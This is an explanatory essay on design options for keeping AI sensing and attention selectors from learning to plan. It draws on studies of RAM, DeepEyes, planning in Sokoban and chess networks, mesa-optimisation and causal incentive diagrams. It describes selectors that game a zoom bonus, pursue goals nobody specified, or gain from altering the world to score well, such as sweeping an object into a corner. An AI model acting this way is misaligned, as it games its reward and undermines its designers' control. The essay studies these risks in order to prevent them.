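# Design options for keeping sensing and attention components non-agentic

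## What would make a sensing or attention component agentic?

Many AI systems take in more data than they can process. A robot's camera can produce more pixels each second than the robot's computer can examine closely, and a single satellite photograph can hold billions of them. Some part of the system therefore has to choose what to process next. This part is a sensing component if it controls a sensor and an attention component if it selects from data already in memory. It is usually trained to choose well. For AI safety, the question is whether that training also teaches the component to plan, so that it chooses where to look now in order to bring about something several looks later. Several designs are intended to prevent this, including fixed scans, rankings that ignore the task, and short planning horizons.

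### Selectors and looks

The pressure to select is clear in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the image encoder. Most standard encoders turn a picture of any resolution into a fixed number of tokens, the units of data the model works on. If B is that number and A is the area the system encodes, each unit of area gets B/A tokens. Cropping to a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height raises the density sixteenfold, but the system no longer sees the other fifteen sixteenths of the picture. In the paper's model, a crop reveals an object only if it contains the object and is dense enough to resolve it. A system that never crops will therefore miss small text, but it also has to choose where to crop, because random crops will mostly land in the wrong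 place.

*Task-driven Processing with Coarse-to-Fine Glimpse-based Active Perception* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same limit in instance detection, which means finding one particular object in a cluttered high-resolution scene. Shrinking the image to fit the model can lose the details that matter. The paper therefore adds a component that runs before the detector, taking a series of narrow glimpses across the scene and using information about the task to close in on the relevant regions.

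A sensing or attention component is a *selector*, the part of a system that decides which input, region, token or sensor setting the system processes next. A *look* is one selection together with the *observation* it returns, such as a glimpse at part of an image, a sensor reading or a token retrieved from memory. The system runs a fixed scan if the designer sets the whole sequence of looks before any observation arrives, and selection is adaptive if earlier observations influence later looks. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, uses this distinction to separate active perception from predetermined movement. It describes a closed loop in which the system determines what evidence the task requires, weighs the estimated value of a candidate observation against what it would take to obtain, and then carries out the next sensing action.

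### Policies, rewards and entropy

A selector's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose where to look next, based on past observations. A designer can write the policy by hand or train it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries choices, receives a numerical score called a *reward*, and adjusts the policy so that choices leading to high scores become more frequent. The *task reward* is the score for success at the system's final job, as distinct from any score the designer gives the selector alone.

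*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation, in which training maximises the expected discounted sum of future rewards. When a selector is trained this way, a look that returns nothing useful now can still earn credit if it makes a later look more rewarding, and training will then reinforce it.

*Planning* is choosing a step because of what it makes possible later. Bengio and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, as when a chess program searches a tree of moves, from implicit planning, as when a trained network proposes a good move instantly. Implicit planning is harder to detect by inspecting a selector, because a learned selector may output a location without any search procedure in its code.

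Reinforcement learning does not guarantee planning either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Think Carefully Before Calling RL Policies Agents*, recommends calling the trained product a policy and leaving open how it computes its outputs, which may or may not involve a shallow internal search toward some represented goal. The post compares calling it an agent from the outset to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal", since both labels assume what has yet to be shown.

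Some selectors seek information, and for these one needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. For an unknown X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

- A fair coin: −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.
- A coin that lands heads nine times in ten: −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The *expected information gain* of a look is the entropy of a specified unknown before the look minus the average entropy that will remain afterward, so it is zero when the result of the look is already certain.

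### A working definition, and its rivals

Here, a component is *agentic* to the extent that it makes choices for their effects on later states, over several steps, to favour some outcome. "Later states" must include the state of the system's own knowledge; otherwise no component that selects from stored data could qualify.

A motion detector that swings a camera toward whatever just moved responds only to the present. A selector that always takes the single look with the highest expected information gain considers the effect of its choice, but only one step ahead. A selector meets the full definition of agentic if it spends three looks mapping the exits of a room so that it can catch a particular person leaving on the fourth. Many real systems will fall somewhere between these cases, so it is usually more useful to ask how agentic a selector is than whether it is agentic.

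Bengio and colleagues, who argue for building advanced AI without agency, break the notion down into three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the scope of a system's actions and the freedom it has among them. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent.
- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing has it. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities does not, but it acquires a preference once someone artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.
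- *Intelligence* covers knowledge, memory and the ability to reason with them.

They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, such as loss of human control, and that removing any one would deal with most of that risk.

The pillars can vary separately in a selector. Its affordances may be tiny (which of a few hundred crops to enlarge) or considerable (where to fly a drone). Its intelligence depends on the network that makes the choices and on whether it remembers earlier looks. Training alone can make it goal-directed, with no added component. As in the classifier example, a selector that is rewarded more for finding one kind of object than another is under pressure to acquire a preference. The working definition is closest to goal-directedness but adds a horizon. Under that definition, affordances and intelligence mostly determine how much a given degree of agency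 can accomplish.

Other definitions would sort the cases differently. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a 1999 textbook that had already found no accepted definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, uses a loose cluster of properties instead of a single definition. One of them is affecting the world with little or no human mediation, and a crop selector would score close to zero on it however far ahead it plans. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades "functional agency" by how a system generates actions, models outcomes and adapts, which is closer to Bengio and colleagues' approach. Some accounts listed in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) require more, such as a first-person perspective. That paper also warns against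 inferring agency from outward behaviour alone, because very different internal processes can produce the same performance.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can attribute agency only relative to a frame, which includes a choice of where the system ends and its environment begins. This is a particular difficulty for components. For a learning algorithm built on a neural network, the boundary could include every layer or only the last few. If it includes only the last few, an attention mechanism earlier in the network is part of the environment. If the boundary is drawn around the attention mechanism instead, the later layers become part of what the mechanism acts on. They add that one can describe anything with outputs as pursuing a goal, even a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20°.

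The argument is philosophical, with a formal proof left to future work. It does not show that concerns about selectors are meaningless. It implies that a designer should fix the system's boundary before asking whether a component is agentic. For a selector, the natural boundary includes only the selector, not the downstream model. The argument also implies that "this selector has a goal" is a weak claim until someone specifies which changes in circumstance would change what it looks at.

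### Why a designer might worry

Policy-based sensing already exists. In *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (2026), a camera captures a low-resolution frame, a "sensor attention policy" chooses which region to read out at full resolution, and a downstream model interprets both. The policy is trained end-to-end with frozen, task-specific perception models, so any improvement from training it must come from better choices of region.

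This is sensible engineering and doesn't imply elaborate plans, but the incentive extends beyond this example. A selector that gets credit for final success gets credit for steering toward it through any sequence of looks that works. Sometimes steering just means finding the right evidence. If the task reward is a flawed measure of what people want, it can also mean choosing the evidence that leads the downstream model to a high-scoring answer. And if looking involves acting on the world, the selector may get credit for changing the scene. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports that Nick Bostrom raised a similar concern about question-answering AI, which could make questions about the world easier to answer by changing or controlling it.

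A tight compute budget adds to the incentive to plan. Liu and colleagues give the example of small text in a large image. A wide view is enough to locate the text but not to read it, and a random zoom will probably miss it. The value comes from taking the wide view first and then zooming in on the text. A selector that learns to take the wide view in order to zoom in the right place has learned a two-step plan, though a harmless one.

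Such planning could easily go unnoticed. Branwen's essay quotes Holden Karnofsky's distinction between a tool, which calculates the best action and displays it to a person, and an agent, which executes the action it calculates. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one. A perception module looks like a tool because its output is a description for something else to use, but the selector inside it executes every choice it computes. Nobody reviews individual crops or attention weights before the system uses them. Branwen, whose larger argument is that agents outcompete tools, counts attention among the "actions internal to a computation" and warns that an intelligent tool AI will contain its own search processes and planners. A safety review that covered only the module that drives the motors or sends the messages would miss planning in the selector.

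### The case that selectors are too narrow to matter

Choosing inputs is arguably too small a job to be dangerous. A crop selector cannot copy itself or send an email; it can only select a rectangle within an image. Bengio and colleagues allow that people might safely operate narrow agentic AIs if limits on capability keep the risk of losing control small enough, especially where the permitted actions are also narrow, but they caution that several narrow systems could collude.

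Eric Drexler goes further in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He holds that autonomous goals are optional in AI because developers select systems for how well they perform tasks, not for survival. Developers can therefore, he argues, build very capable systems from parts with firmly bounded authority and resources. But he concedes that reinforcement learning with environmental interaction, or an architecture that maintains goals persistently, can produce what he calls "contingent agency". A selector trained by trial and error on task reward fits that description fairly well. Drexler and the worried designer largely agree that this kind of agency comes from particular design choices and that other design choices can address it.

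The narrowness argument looks convincing for a small network that ranks crops of a stored image, but it is much weaker for a larger selector. Liu and colleagues' own method, FOVEA, starts from crops proposed by the vision-language model, so a general-purpose model influences where the system looks. The argument is weaker still when looking means flying a drone or querying an outside service, because the available actions are then no longer limited to a list of image crops.

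### Four things to restrict

To keep a selector at the low end of the scale, a designer can restrict the range of possible looks, the score that ranks them, the horizon (the number of future steps whose results count in the choice), and the training signal that shapes the selector's parameters. Bengio and colleagues recommend limiting the scope of actions and the planning horizon to make AI agents in general less dangerous. For their own non-agentic design, they also want a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalizes this condition as "consequence-invariant" training.

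The score and the training signal are distinct. The score ranks looks while the system is running, whereas the training signal shapes the system beforehand. FOVEA involves no additional training, so no task reward shapes its crop-refinement procedure, but its score still estimates how much a crop would help answer the user's question. The same procedure can run greedily or with look-ahead, so its horizon is a separate choice. A network that outputs a location directly may have no explicit score for a designer to restrict, and control over what it pursues then has to come mainly through the training signal.

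Each of the main design options restricts one of the four.

| Design option | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or exhaustive scan | Range of looks: one permitted look at each step | How someone chose the sequence |
| Task-independent saliency (ranking inputs by how much they stand out, without knowing the task) | Score | Range of looks, horizon |
| Expected information gain alone | Score: only the reduction in uncertainty about a named unknown counts | Choice of unknown, horizon |
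| Short horizon | Horizon: in the one-step (*myopic*) case, only the next look's result counts | Score, training signal |
| Decoupled training | Training signal: the selector has its own fixed objective and gets no gradient or reward from the downstream task | Content of that objective, horizon |

A designer can combine these restrictions, and often should, because a single one may still leave considerable room for agentic behaviour. For example, a selector that ranks looks purely by information can still plan ten looks ahead, and a one-step selector can still favour a particular outcome if its score rewards that outcome.

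### A search over 64 cells

A small search problem lets us compare the options numerically. An object is in one of 64 cells, each equally likely, and the cells form 8 blocks of 8. The selector can look at a single cell or a whole block, and each observation shows without error whether the object is there. The object does not move, and the system's final task is to name its cell. The initial entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

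All four restrictions can be applied in this grid. A designer can permit only single-cell looks, or fix their order in advance. The score can be the chance that the next look finds the object's exact cell, or the information that the look should bring. The horizon can cover one look or several. Training can reward the selector for the system's correct final answer or for meeting a separate objective. A block look cannot identify the exact cell by itself, because even a positive result leaves eight candidates. If the score counts only finding the exact cell, a block look has value only when the selector takes later looks into account.

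## How do attention policies trained on task reward behave, and do they plan?

Each option in the table removes something from the same starting design. In that design, the selector may look anywhere, for as many steps as its budget allows, and it learns only from whether the whole system got the final answer right. How useful the restrictions are depends on what such a selector learns.

### The Recurrent Attention Model

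Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built an image classifier that never processes a whole image in full detail. Their Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) repeats one cycle a fixed number of times:

1. *Glimpse.* The system cuts several square patches out of the image around the current location, each twice as wide as the last, and shrinks them all to the same size. The centre stays sharp while the surroundings become coarse.
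2. *State.* A recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next, merges the glimpse and its location into that vector. The vector is the system's only memory of earlier glimpses.
3. *Next location.* A single linear layer turns the vector into a point in the image. The system draws the next location at random from around that point, so training can compare slightly different choices.

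After the last glimpse, a classifier uses the vector to predict the digit in the image. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and earlier steps receive no reward.

The classifier can learn from labelled images in the ordinary way. The location layer cannot, because nobody has labels for the best sequence of glimpses. Mnih and colleagues therefore train it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that shifts the layer's parameters θ in the direction

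Σₜ ∇θ log π(lₜ | s₁:ₜ) · (R − bₜ).

Here π(lₜ | s₁:ₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the location it picked at step t, given its observations so far. R is the final reward, and the baseline bₜ is the reward the system has learned to expect at that point. Moving along the gradient of log π makes a choice more probable. Because all of RAM's reward arrives at the end, R is the same for every t, so an unexpected success makes the first glimpse more probable as well as the last.

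The rule has no term for how much each glimpse helped. A useless glimpse gains probability in lucky episodes and loses it in unlucky ones, and over many episodes the changes roughly cancel. Only glimpses that raise the chance of eventual success become more likely overall.

In the 64-cell grid, REINFORCE starts to favour opening with a block once the later looks are good enough to use the result. The selector gets eight looks, and then the system names the most likely cell. If the last seven looks go to single cells on a fixed list, opening with a block and opening with one more cell each lead to the right answer in 9 cases out of 64, so REINFORCE gets no signal favouring either. If the later looks instead try blocks until one contains the object and then check that block's cells one at a time, a block opening succeeds in 37 cases out of 64 and a single-cell opening in only 30.

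RAM learned useful sequences of this general kind. On small images of centred digits, its error rate was 42.85% with one random glimpse and 1.29% with six glimpses, about the same as a simple network that processed the full image. On larger images with eight pieces of clutter, its error rate with eight glimpses was 10.83%, compared with 16.51% for a convolutional network (the standard image-processing design of the time) with a similar number of parameters.

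Mnih and colleagues also trained RAM to play a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, with a reward only for the catch. The best version caught the ball about 85% of the time and learned to follow it with its glimpses near the bottom of the screen, without being rewarded for tracking. So rewarding only a final result can produce gaze that looks purposeful. But following a ball does not require look-ahead, since keeping the glimpse near the ball's last position is mostly enough.

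### Models that zoom while they reason

Developers now train far larger selectors on the same principle. OpenAI's o3 model popularised "thinking with images", in which a vision-language model crops and enlarges parts of a picture during its written reasoning. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI had not disclosed how this works internally, and they train an open counterpart.

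They start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. After each stretch of reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a box. In the second case, software returns the enlarged crop and adds it to the model's input. The model can do this up to six times per question. For a complete attempt τ, the reward is

R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + R_tool(τ), with the last term counted only if the answer is correct.

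R_acc scores the answer, R_format penalises badly structured output, and R_tool is a bonus for zooming at least once. The training algorithm samples sixteen attempts at each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest of their group. As in RAM, the score applies to the whole attempt, including the coordinates of the first crop. But DeepEyes has no separate location layer. The same network chooses the crops, reasons about them and answers, so the selector is hard to isolate.

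Zheng and colleagues tested the trained model on V* and HR-Bench, two sets of questions about small objects in very large images. They also trained variants without the zoom or with a different bonus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
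| Zoom available, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom available, bonus even for wrong answers | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepEyes (bonus only with a correct answer) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Training a text-only version, without any zoom, accounts for 17.3 of the 18.9 points gained on V*. The text-only version also scores slightly higher at 4K in Zheng and colleagues' own results, although they write that zooming wins on every benchmark. Zooming makes a large difference only on the 8K images, where the text-only version scores 11.8 points lower. ZoomEye, which uses a hand-written search procedure, scored 90.6 on V* in the same comparison, so reaching that score did not require a learned policy.

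In the row without a bonus, where only the answer and its format earned reward, the model soon stopped zooming altogether, and its scores on both HR-Bench sets fell below those of the original model. This is perhaps the most surprising row, since one might expect an unrestricted selector to be too clever about where it looks.

Over 80 training iterations, the full version first explored, then zoomed very often, and finally made fewer, better-aimed crops. Zheng and colleagues interpret the last phase as "implicit planning", in which the model narrows down the region internally before it zooms to confirm. That is possible, but their evidence is the number of crops and how well they overlap the target. A model that had only become better at spotting small objects in the wide view would produce the same changes in both, and they ran no experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

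*ViRA* (2026), which presents a newer zooming agent, reports that audits of such agents often find that the returned crops matter little and that most of the gains come from the underlying model. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the recent literature. *S1-VL* (2026) partly attributes this to training data full of redundant visual operations, from which a model may learn spurious associations between tool use and reasoning.

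The reward is another possible explanation. *ViRA* points out that a score for the final answer cannot distinguish an answer the model read from the image from one it based on prior expectations. DeepEyes gives the bonus to any successful attempt that includes a zoom, even if it would have succeeded without one. Some newer rewards therefore give credit only for crops that cover the relevant evidence, or for zooms that do better than a random crop or no crop.

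If a crop has no influence on the answer, the model can hardly have planned it as a step toward that answer. The model could still have chosen the crop to earn the bonus, which would be a small example of a selector learning to direct its attention for reasons other than gathering information.

The range of actions available to these policies is also growing. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully* lists several successors to DeepEyes, including DeepEyesV2, which can run code and search as well as crop. Evidence from policies that only crop may not apply well to these successors.

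### Orderly gaze without foresight

*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision system that takes four glimpses of each image, with each glimpse sharp in the middle and blurred toward the edges. A small network scores a 64 × 64 map of candidate locations, and the system samples each new location from those scores. The reward for each choice is the drop in the system's prediction error between that glimpse and the next, and later drops don't count toward it.

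The resulting gaze goes to informative places, differs between tasks, and avoids places the system has recently looked at, although the designers added no penalty for going back. The system learned this without any glimpse being credited for results at later steps. Its memory records how clearly it has resolved each part of the image, and a second glimpse at a sharp region usually reduces the error very little. An orderly sequence of glimpses is therefore weak evidence of planning.

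Hassler and colleagues also tried giving each glimpse credit for later improvements, as RAM does. These versions generalised worse when the system ran for more glimpses than it had been trained on. This result comes from one design, but it suggests that multi-step credit is not always better.

They also describe AdaGlimpse, an earlier system that could set both the position and the scale of each glimpse, and that learned to begin with an overview before zooming in on details. This is the two-step pattern from the previous section. The system may predict what the overview will make possible, or it may follow a habit, since "wide first, then narrow" works on almost any image and requires no prediction. In either case, training selected the opening for its later effects. The difference would appear in an unusual situation, where a planner could adapt but a system following a habit would act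 as before.

Longer sequences matter more in robotics. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) trains a selector to choose which object a robot should point its gaze at during each stage of a manipulation task. The selector is rewarded when its views help a second network, trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, predict the right action. The method explicitly aims to encourage sequences of fixations that improve task performance, so such systems would be a good place to look for planning.

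A limited search found no study that has done so for gaze policies like this one or for zooming models. The direct evidence about learned planning comes from networks that choose moves in games.

### Planning inside game-playing networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, and it is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. Bush and colleagues say the network plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and these sequences influence what it does.

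They began with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity already contained information about its future moves.

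Together, the predictions across the board formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers forced the player to stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect from a search given more time.

The last experiment tested whether the routes guide behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one, then altered the network's activity by adding the patterns that their probes associated with the long path. Depending on the layer, the player took the long path in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random patterns of similar strength. The same method rerouted a box in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random patterns. The random results varied a great deal between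 repetitions, but the gap is hard to explain if the decoded routes are only a by-product.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with an external search through possible moves. The researchers studied the network alone, which outputs move probabilities for a position in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solves and a weaker version does not, assuming that simple rules of thumb would fail on these.

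The main technique was to run the network on a puzzle and replace its activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in one layer at the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify that second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

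The chess result is relevant to selectors because an attention component took part in the look-ahead. One attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the input, often carried information from the future move's square back to the first move's square. Deleting that connection cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The head doesn't choose moves by itself, so it is better described as part of a planner than as a planner.

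The other is that this version of the network learned from moves that an earlier model had found by search, rather than being trained directly on winning. Imitating those moves was apparently enough for it to acquire some look-ahead of its own.

Neither result shows that training normally produces planning. Jenner and colleagues chose unusually difficult positions, and they note that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so a network may contain the mechanism and not act on it. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would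 learn to plan in a generic environment.

Results from games are also weak evidence about selectors. A bad push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a bad crop from a stored image uses up one look and leaves the image unchanged. Short-sighted choices therefore reduce a selector's reward less, so training selects less strongly for foresight.

### The argument from learned optimisation

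There is a more general argument for expecting planning even where nobody has looked for it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They are concerned that training, which is itself a search, may produce a network that also searches. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. The argument applies to a selector as follows.

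1. *Good performance takes a minimum amount of optimisation, and this can happen in two places.* Training can tune the selector's habits in advance, or it can produce a selector that works out good looks while it runs.

2. *Varied tasks favour searching at run time.* Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total amount P of optimisation to spend, and building a selector that can do an amount x of its own costs f(x). The rest gets divided among the N situations, so each benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, which means that extra run-time search is worthwhile until the next unit costs N units of training effort. N is small for a selector that handles only centred digits. It is much larger for a zooming model that handles charts, tiny objects and difficult reasoning problems.

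3. *Training tends to favour compact solutions.* "Find the look that would settle the question" takes less space than a separate habit for every type of scene.

4. *Training can get there by small improvements.* This is a real obstacle. In the grid, a block opening earns nothing extra until the later looks can exploit it, and a search procedure might similarly bring no benefit until most of its parts exist.

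5. *The objective of the search may not match the reward.* Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and performance in training cannot tell the two apart. A selector that practised on images where the answer always lay beside bold text could likewise end up searching for bold text.

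If all five conditions hold, training on task reward can produce a selector that plans several steps ahead toward a goal nobody specified. The first four concern whether the selector plans at all, and only the fifth concerns which goal it pursues, so a selector could plan and still pursue exactly what its designer intended.

Some of the premises are better supported than others. Hubinger and colleagues offer the first as a hypothesis and say that the model behind the second makes many questionable simplifications. The Sokoban result supports the fourth, since ordinary reinforcement learning produced something close to an internal search. It is less clear whether the network also represents an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

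A few learned rules may capture nearly all the benefit available to a small selector with short episodes, leaving little to gain from planning. RAM chooses locations with a single linear layer and takes at most eight glimpses in the published tests. Hassler and colleagues' system makes only three choices after a fixed first glimpse. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task where simple rules make search unnecessary. They also expect pre-tuned rules to be favoured over search wherever developers spend much more computation on training a model than on running it, and they suggest restricting tasks to make mesa-optimisers less likely.

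The weak point in this reply is "small", because the Sokoban network plans with only three recurrent layers of 32 channels each. The fact that short-sighted choices rarely reduce its task reward probably does more than its size to keep a glimpse selector from learning to plan.

Most of the reply does not apply to zooming models. They have billions of parameters, they train on varied problems, and their written reasoning can carry an intention from one crop to the next. They also start from language models that learned from human writing, and Hubinger and colleagues list the need to model people as another factor that favours mesa-optimisation, because people are optimisers. The only remaining reason to doubt that these models plan is the limit of a few zooms per question, which a designer could raise at any time.

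Limiting compute can either discourage or encourage planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage internal search, since training then favors policies whose habits are worked out in advance. Giving the selector very little computation for each choice has that effect, but giving it very few looks encourages planning. With 63 looks in the grid, checking cells one at a time always locates the object, so planning doesn't improve the final answer. With eight looks, starting with blocks of cells and then following up on them raises the success rate from 9 in 64 to 37 in 64.

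## Does it matter whether attention reads stored data or moves a sensor?

Whether attention reads stored data or moves a sensor affects how much a plan or a mistake can change outside the system. A selector that crops a saved photograph can choose an unhelpful crop, but it cannot damage the photograph. A robot that lifts a cloth to see what is underneath is also choosing where to look, but it moves the cloth. Selectors can learn to plan in both settings, since that depends mostly on how they are trained and how many steps are scored.

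### From attention weights to pushing things

Attention in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, gives each stored token i a weight aᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the layer passes on the average Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the list of numbers that token i contributes. Raising one weight from 0.1 to 0.9 changes what the later layers receive but not the stored tokens. Similarly, a system that crops a saved photograph can return to any part it skipped.

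At the other end, *Act, Sense, Act* (2026) describes robots that move their viewpoint, adjust their posture or explore a scene to find what a task requires. What they find determines what they do next, such as grasping with the left hand if the target is on the left. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) defines an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, and then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where. A motion detector that swings a camera toward movement doesn't meet that definition, but it does perform active sensing in the broader meaning of selecting input by acting in the world.

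Bohg, Hausman and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Perception*, survey robots that use force to perceive. They separate *forceful interaction*, which means any action that exerts a force on the environment, from actions that change only the sensor's own settings, such as its position or zoom. Two of their examples show what the force is for:

- *Counting blocks.* Two Lego blocks sit together on a table. A robot would struggle to tell from a still scene how many objects there are, and more viewpoints or a closer zoom would not help. Once something lifts the top block, the answer is easy to see.
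- *Weighing a ball.* No viewpoint reveals a ball's weight. Watching a person push it shows that the ball is separate from the table, but the robot doesn't know how hard the person pushed. If the robot pushes the ball itself, it knows the force and can work out the weight from how far the ball rolls.

People benefit from handling objects too. Bohg and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people had to find a matching object among irregular shapes. Participants were right 49% of the time with a single image, 72% when they saw the objects rotating, and 99% when they could touch and turn them.

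A robot can use force without changing the scene, as when it slides a finger along a surface to identify the material. Shaking a tray, however, moves everything on it. An unusual case in the survey involves no sensing. Erdmann and Mason wrote a program that tilts a tray holding a part in an unknown orientation. Each tilt slides the part against the walls and rules out some orientations until only one is left, so the robot knows the part's orientation by having forced the part into it.

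### Tracing a path from the choice to the score

The tray raises the question of whether a selector that can affect the world stands to gain from changing what it is supposed to observe. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) provides a formal test. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The diagram contains a decision D, a score U and any number of other variables. An arrow from a variable into D means that the decision-maker observes that variable before choosing. For a selector that looks many times, D can stand for the choice of its whole policy.

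Given observations o, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here X_d is the value X would have under choice d, and U(X_d) is the score if X had that value but the decision's other effects stayed the same. In other words, the test is whether the selector could change the score by using its choice to influence only X.

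Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U. Without that chain, an optimal policy has no such incentive, however capable the system is. Even with the chain, whether the incentive exists depends on the model's numerical values.

For a selector that crops a stored image, the diagram has three chains:

- choice of crop → crop contents → answer → score
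- image → crop contents → answer → score
- image → correct answer → score

Only the first begins at the choice. The selector can therefore have an incentive to control the crop contents and the downstream model's answer, but not the image or whatever the image shows. For a sensor that moves and may disturb the scene, three chains begin at the choice:

- choice of action → sensor position → observation → answer → score
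- choice of action → scene → observation → answer → score
- choice of action → scene → correct answer → score

The last two involve changing the world. The second rewards disturbing the scene to get a better view, and the third rewards changing the facts to make them easier to report, as the tilting tray does.

The 64-cell grid shows how large the third effect can be. Suppose the object can now move and the system gets one action before it names a cell. It can look at a single cell, or it can blindly sweep the whole grid, which moves the object into one corner. Looking gives the right answer in 2 cases out of 64, one by finding the object and one by a lucky guess. If the answer is scored against the object's final position, sweeping and answering "corner" is always right. The test keeps the answer "corner" but leaves the object where it would have been after a look. The chance of success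 drops from 1 to 1/64, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the object's position.

A designer can remove the third chain by scoring the answer against the object's starting position. Sweeping then leaves the robot with only a blind guess, which has a 1 in 64 chance of being right, so looking is the better choice. The chain through the observation remains, and the designer will usually want it, because it rewards the robot for lifting the cloth. But it would also reward the robot for knocking over a shelf that blocked the view.

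If nothing in the scene reacts to the sensor, the diagram has no arrow from the action to the scene, so neither of these chains exists. The diagram for a camera turning in an empty warehouse is then nearly the same as the one for a crop selector, adding only the camera's position. For incentives, the boundary is therefore closer to Bohg and colleagues' distinction between changing the sensor and changing the environment than to the one between software and hardware.

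Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It cannot measure how strong an incentive is. The designer has to know the causal structure, so an overlooked causal link gives false reassurance. The test also ignores side effects, meaning changes that don't influence the score, so a selector may harm someone without having any incentive to.

### Retrieval, search, logs and watched subjects

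Many systems fall between one that reads a saved photograph and one that moves a robot arm. For these, a designer needs to ask what looking can change and whether that change can affect the score.

A system that retrieves from a private index searches documents that its operator holds and passes the closest matches to a language model. If the collection is a frozen copy, retrieval is much like cropping a very large page, and the only person affected is the operator, who pays for the computation. This changes if the system saves its own answers back into the collection, or if the software ranks documents higher because earlier searches retrieved them. Each search can then alter what later searches return, including other people's, so the choice of what to retrieve can affect later scores through the collection.

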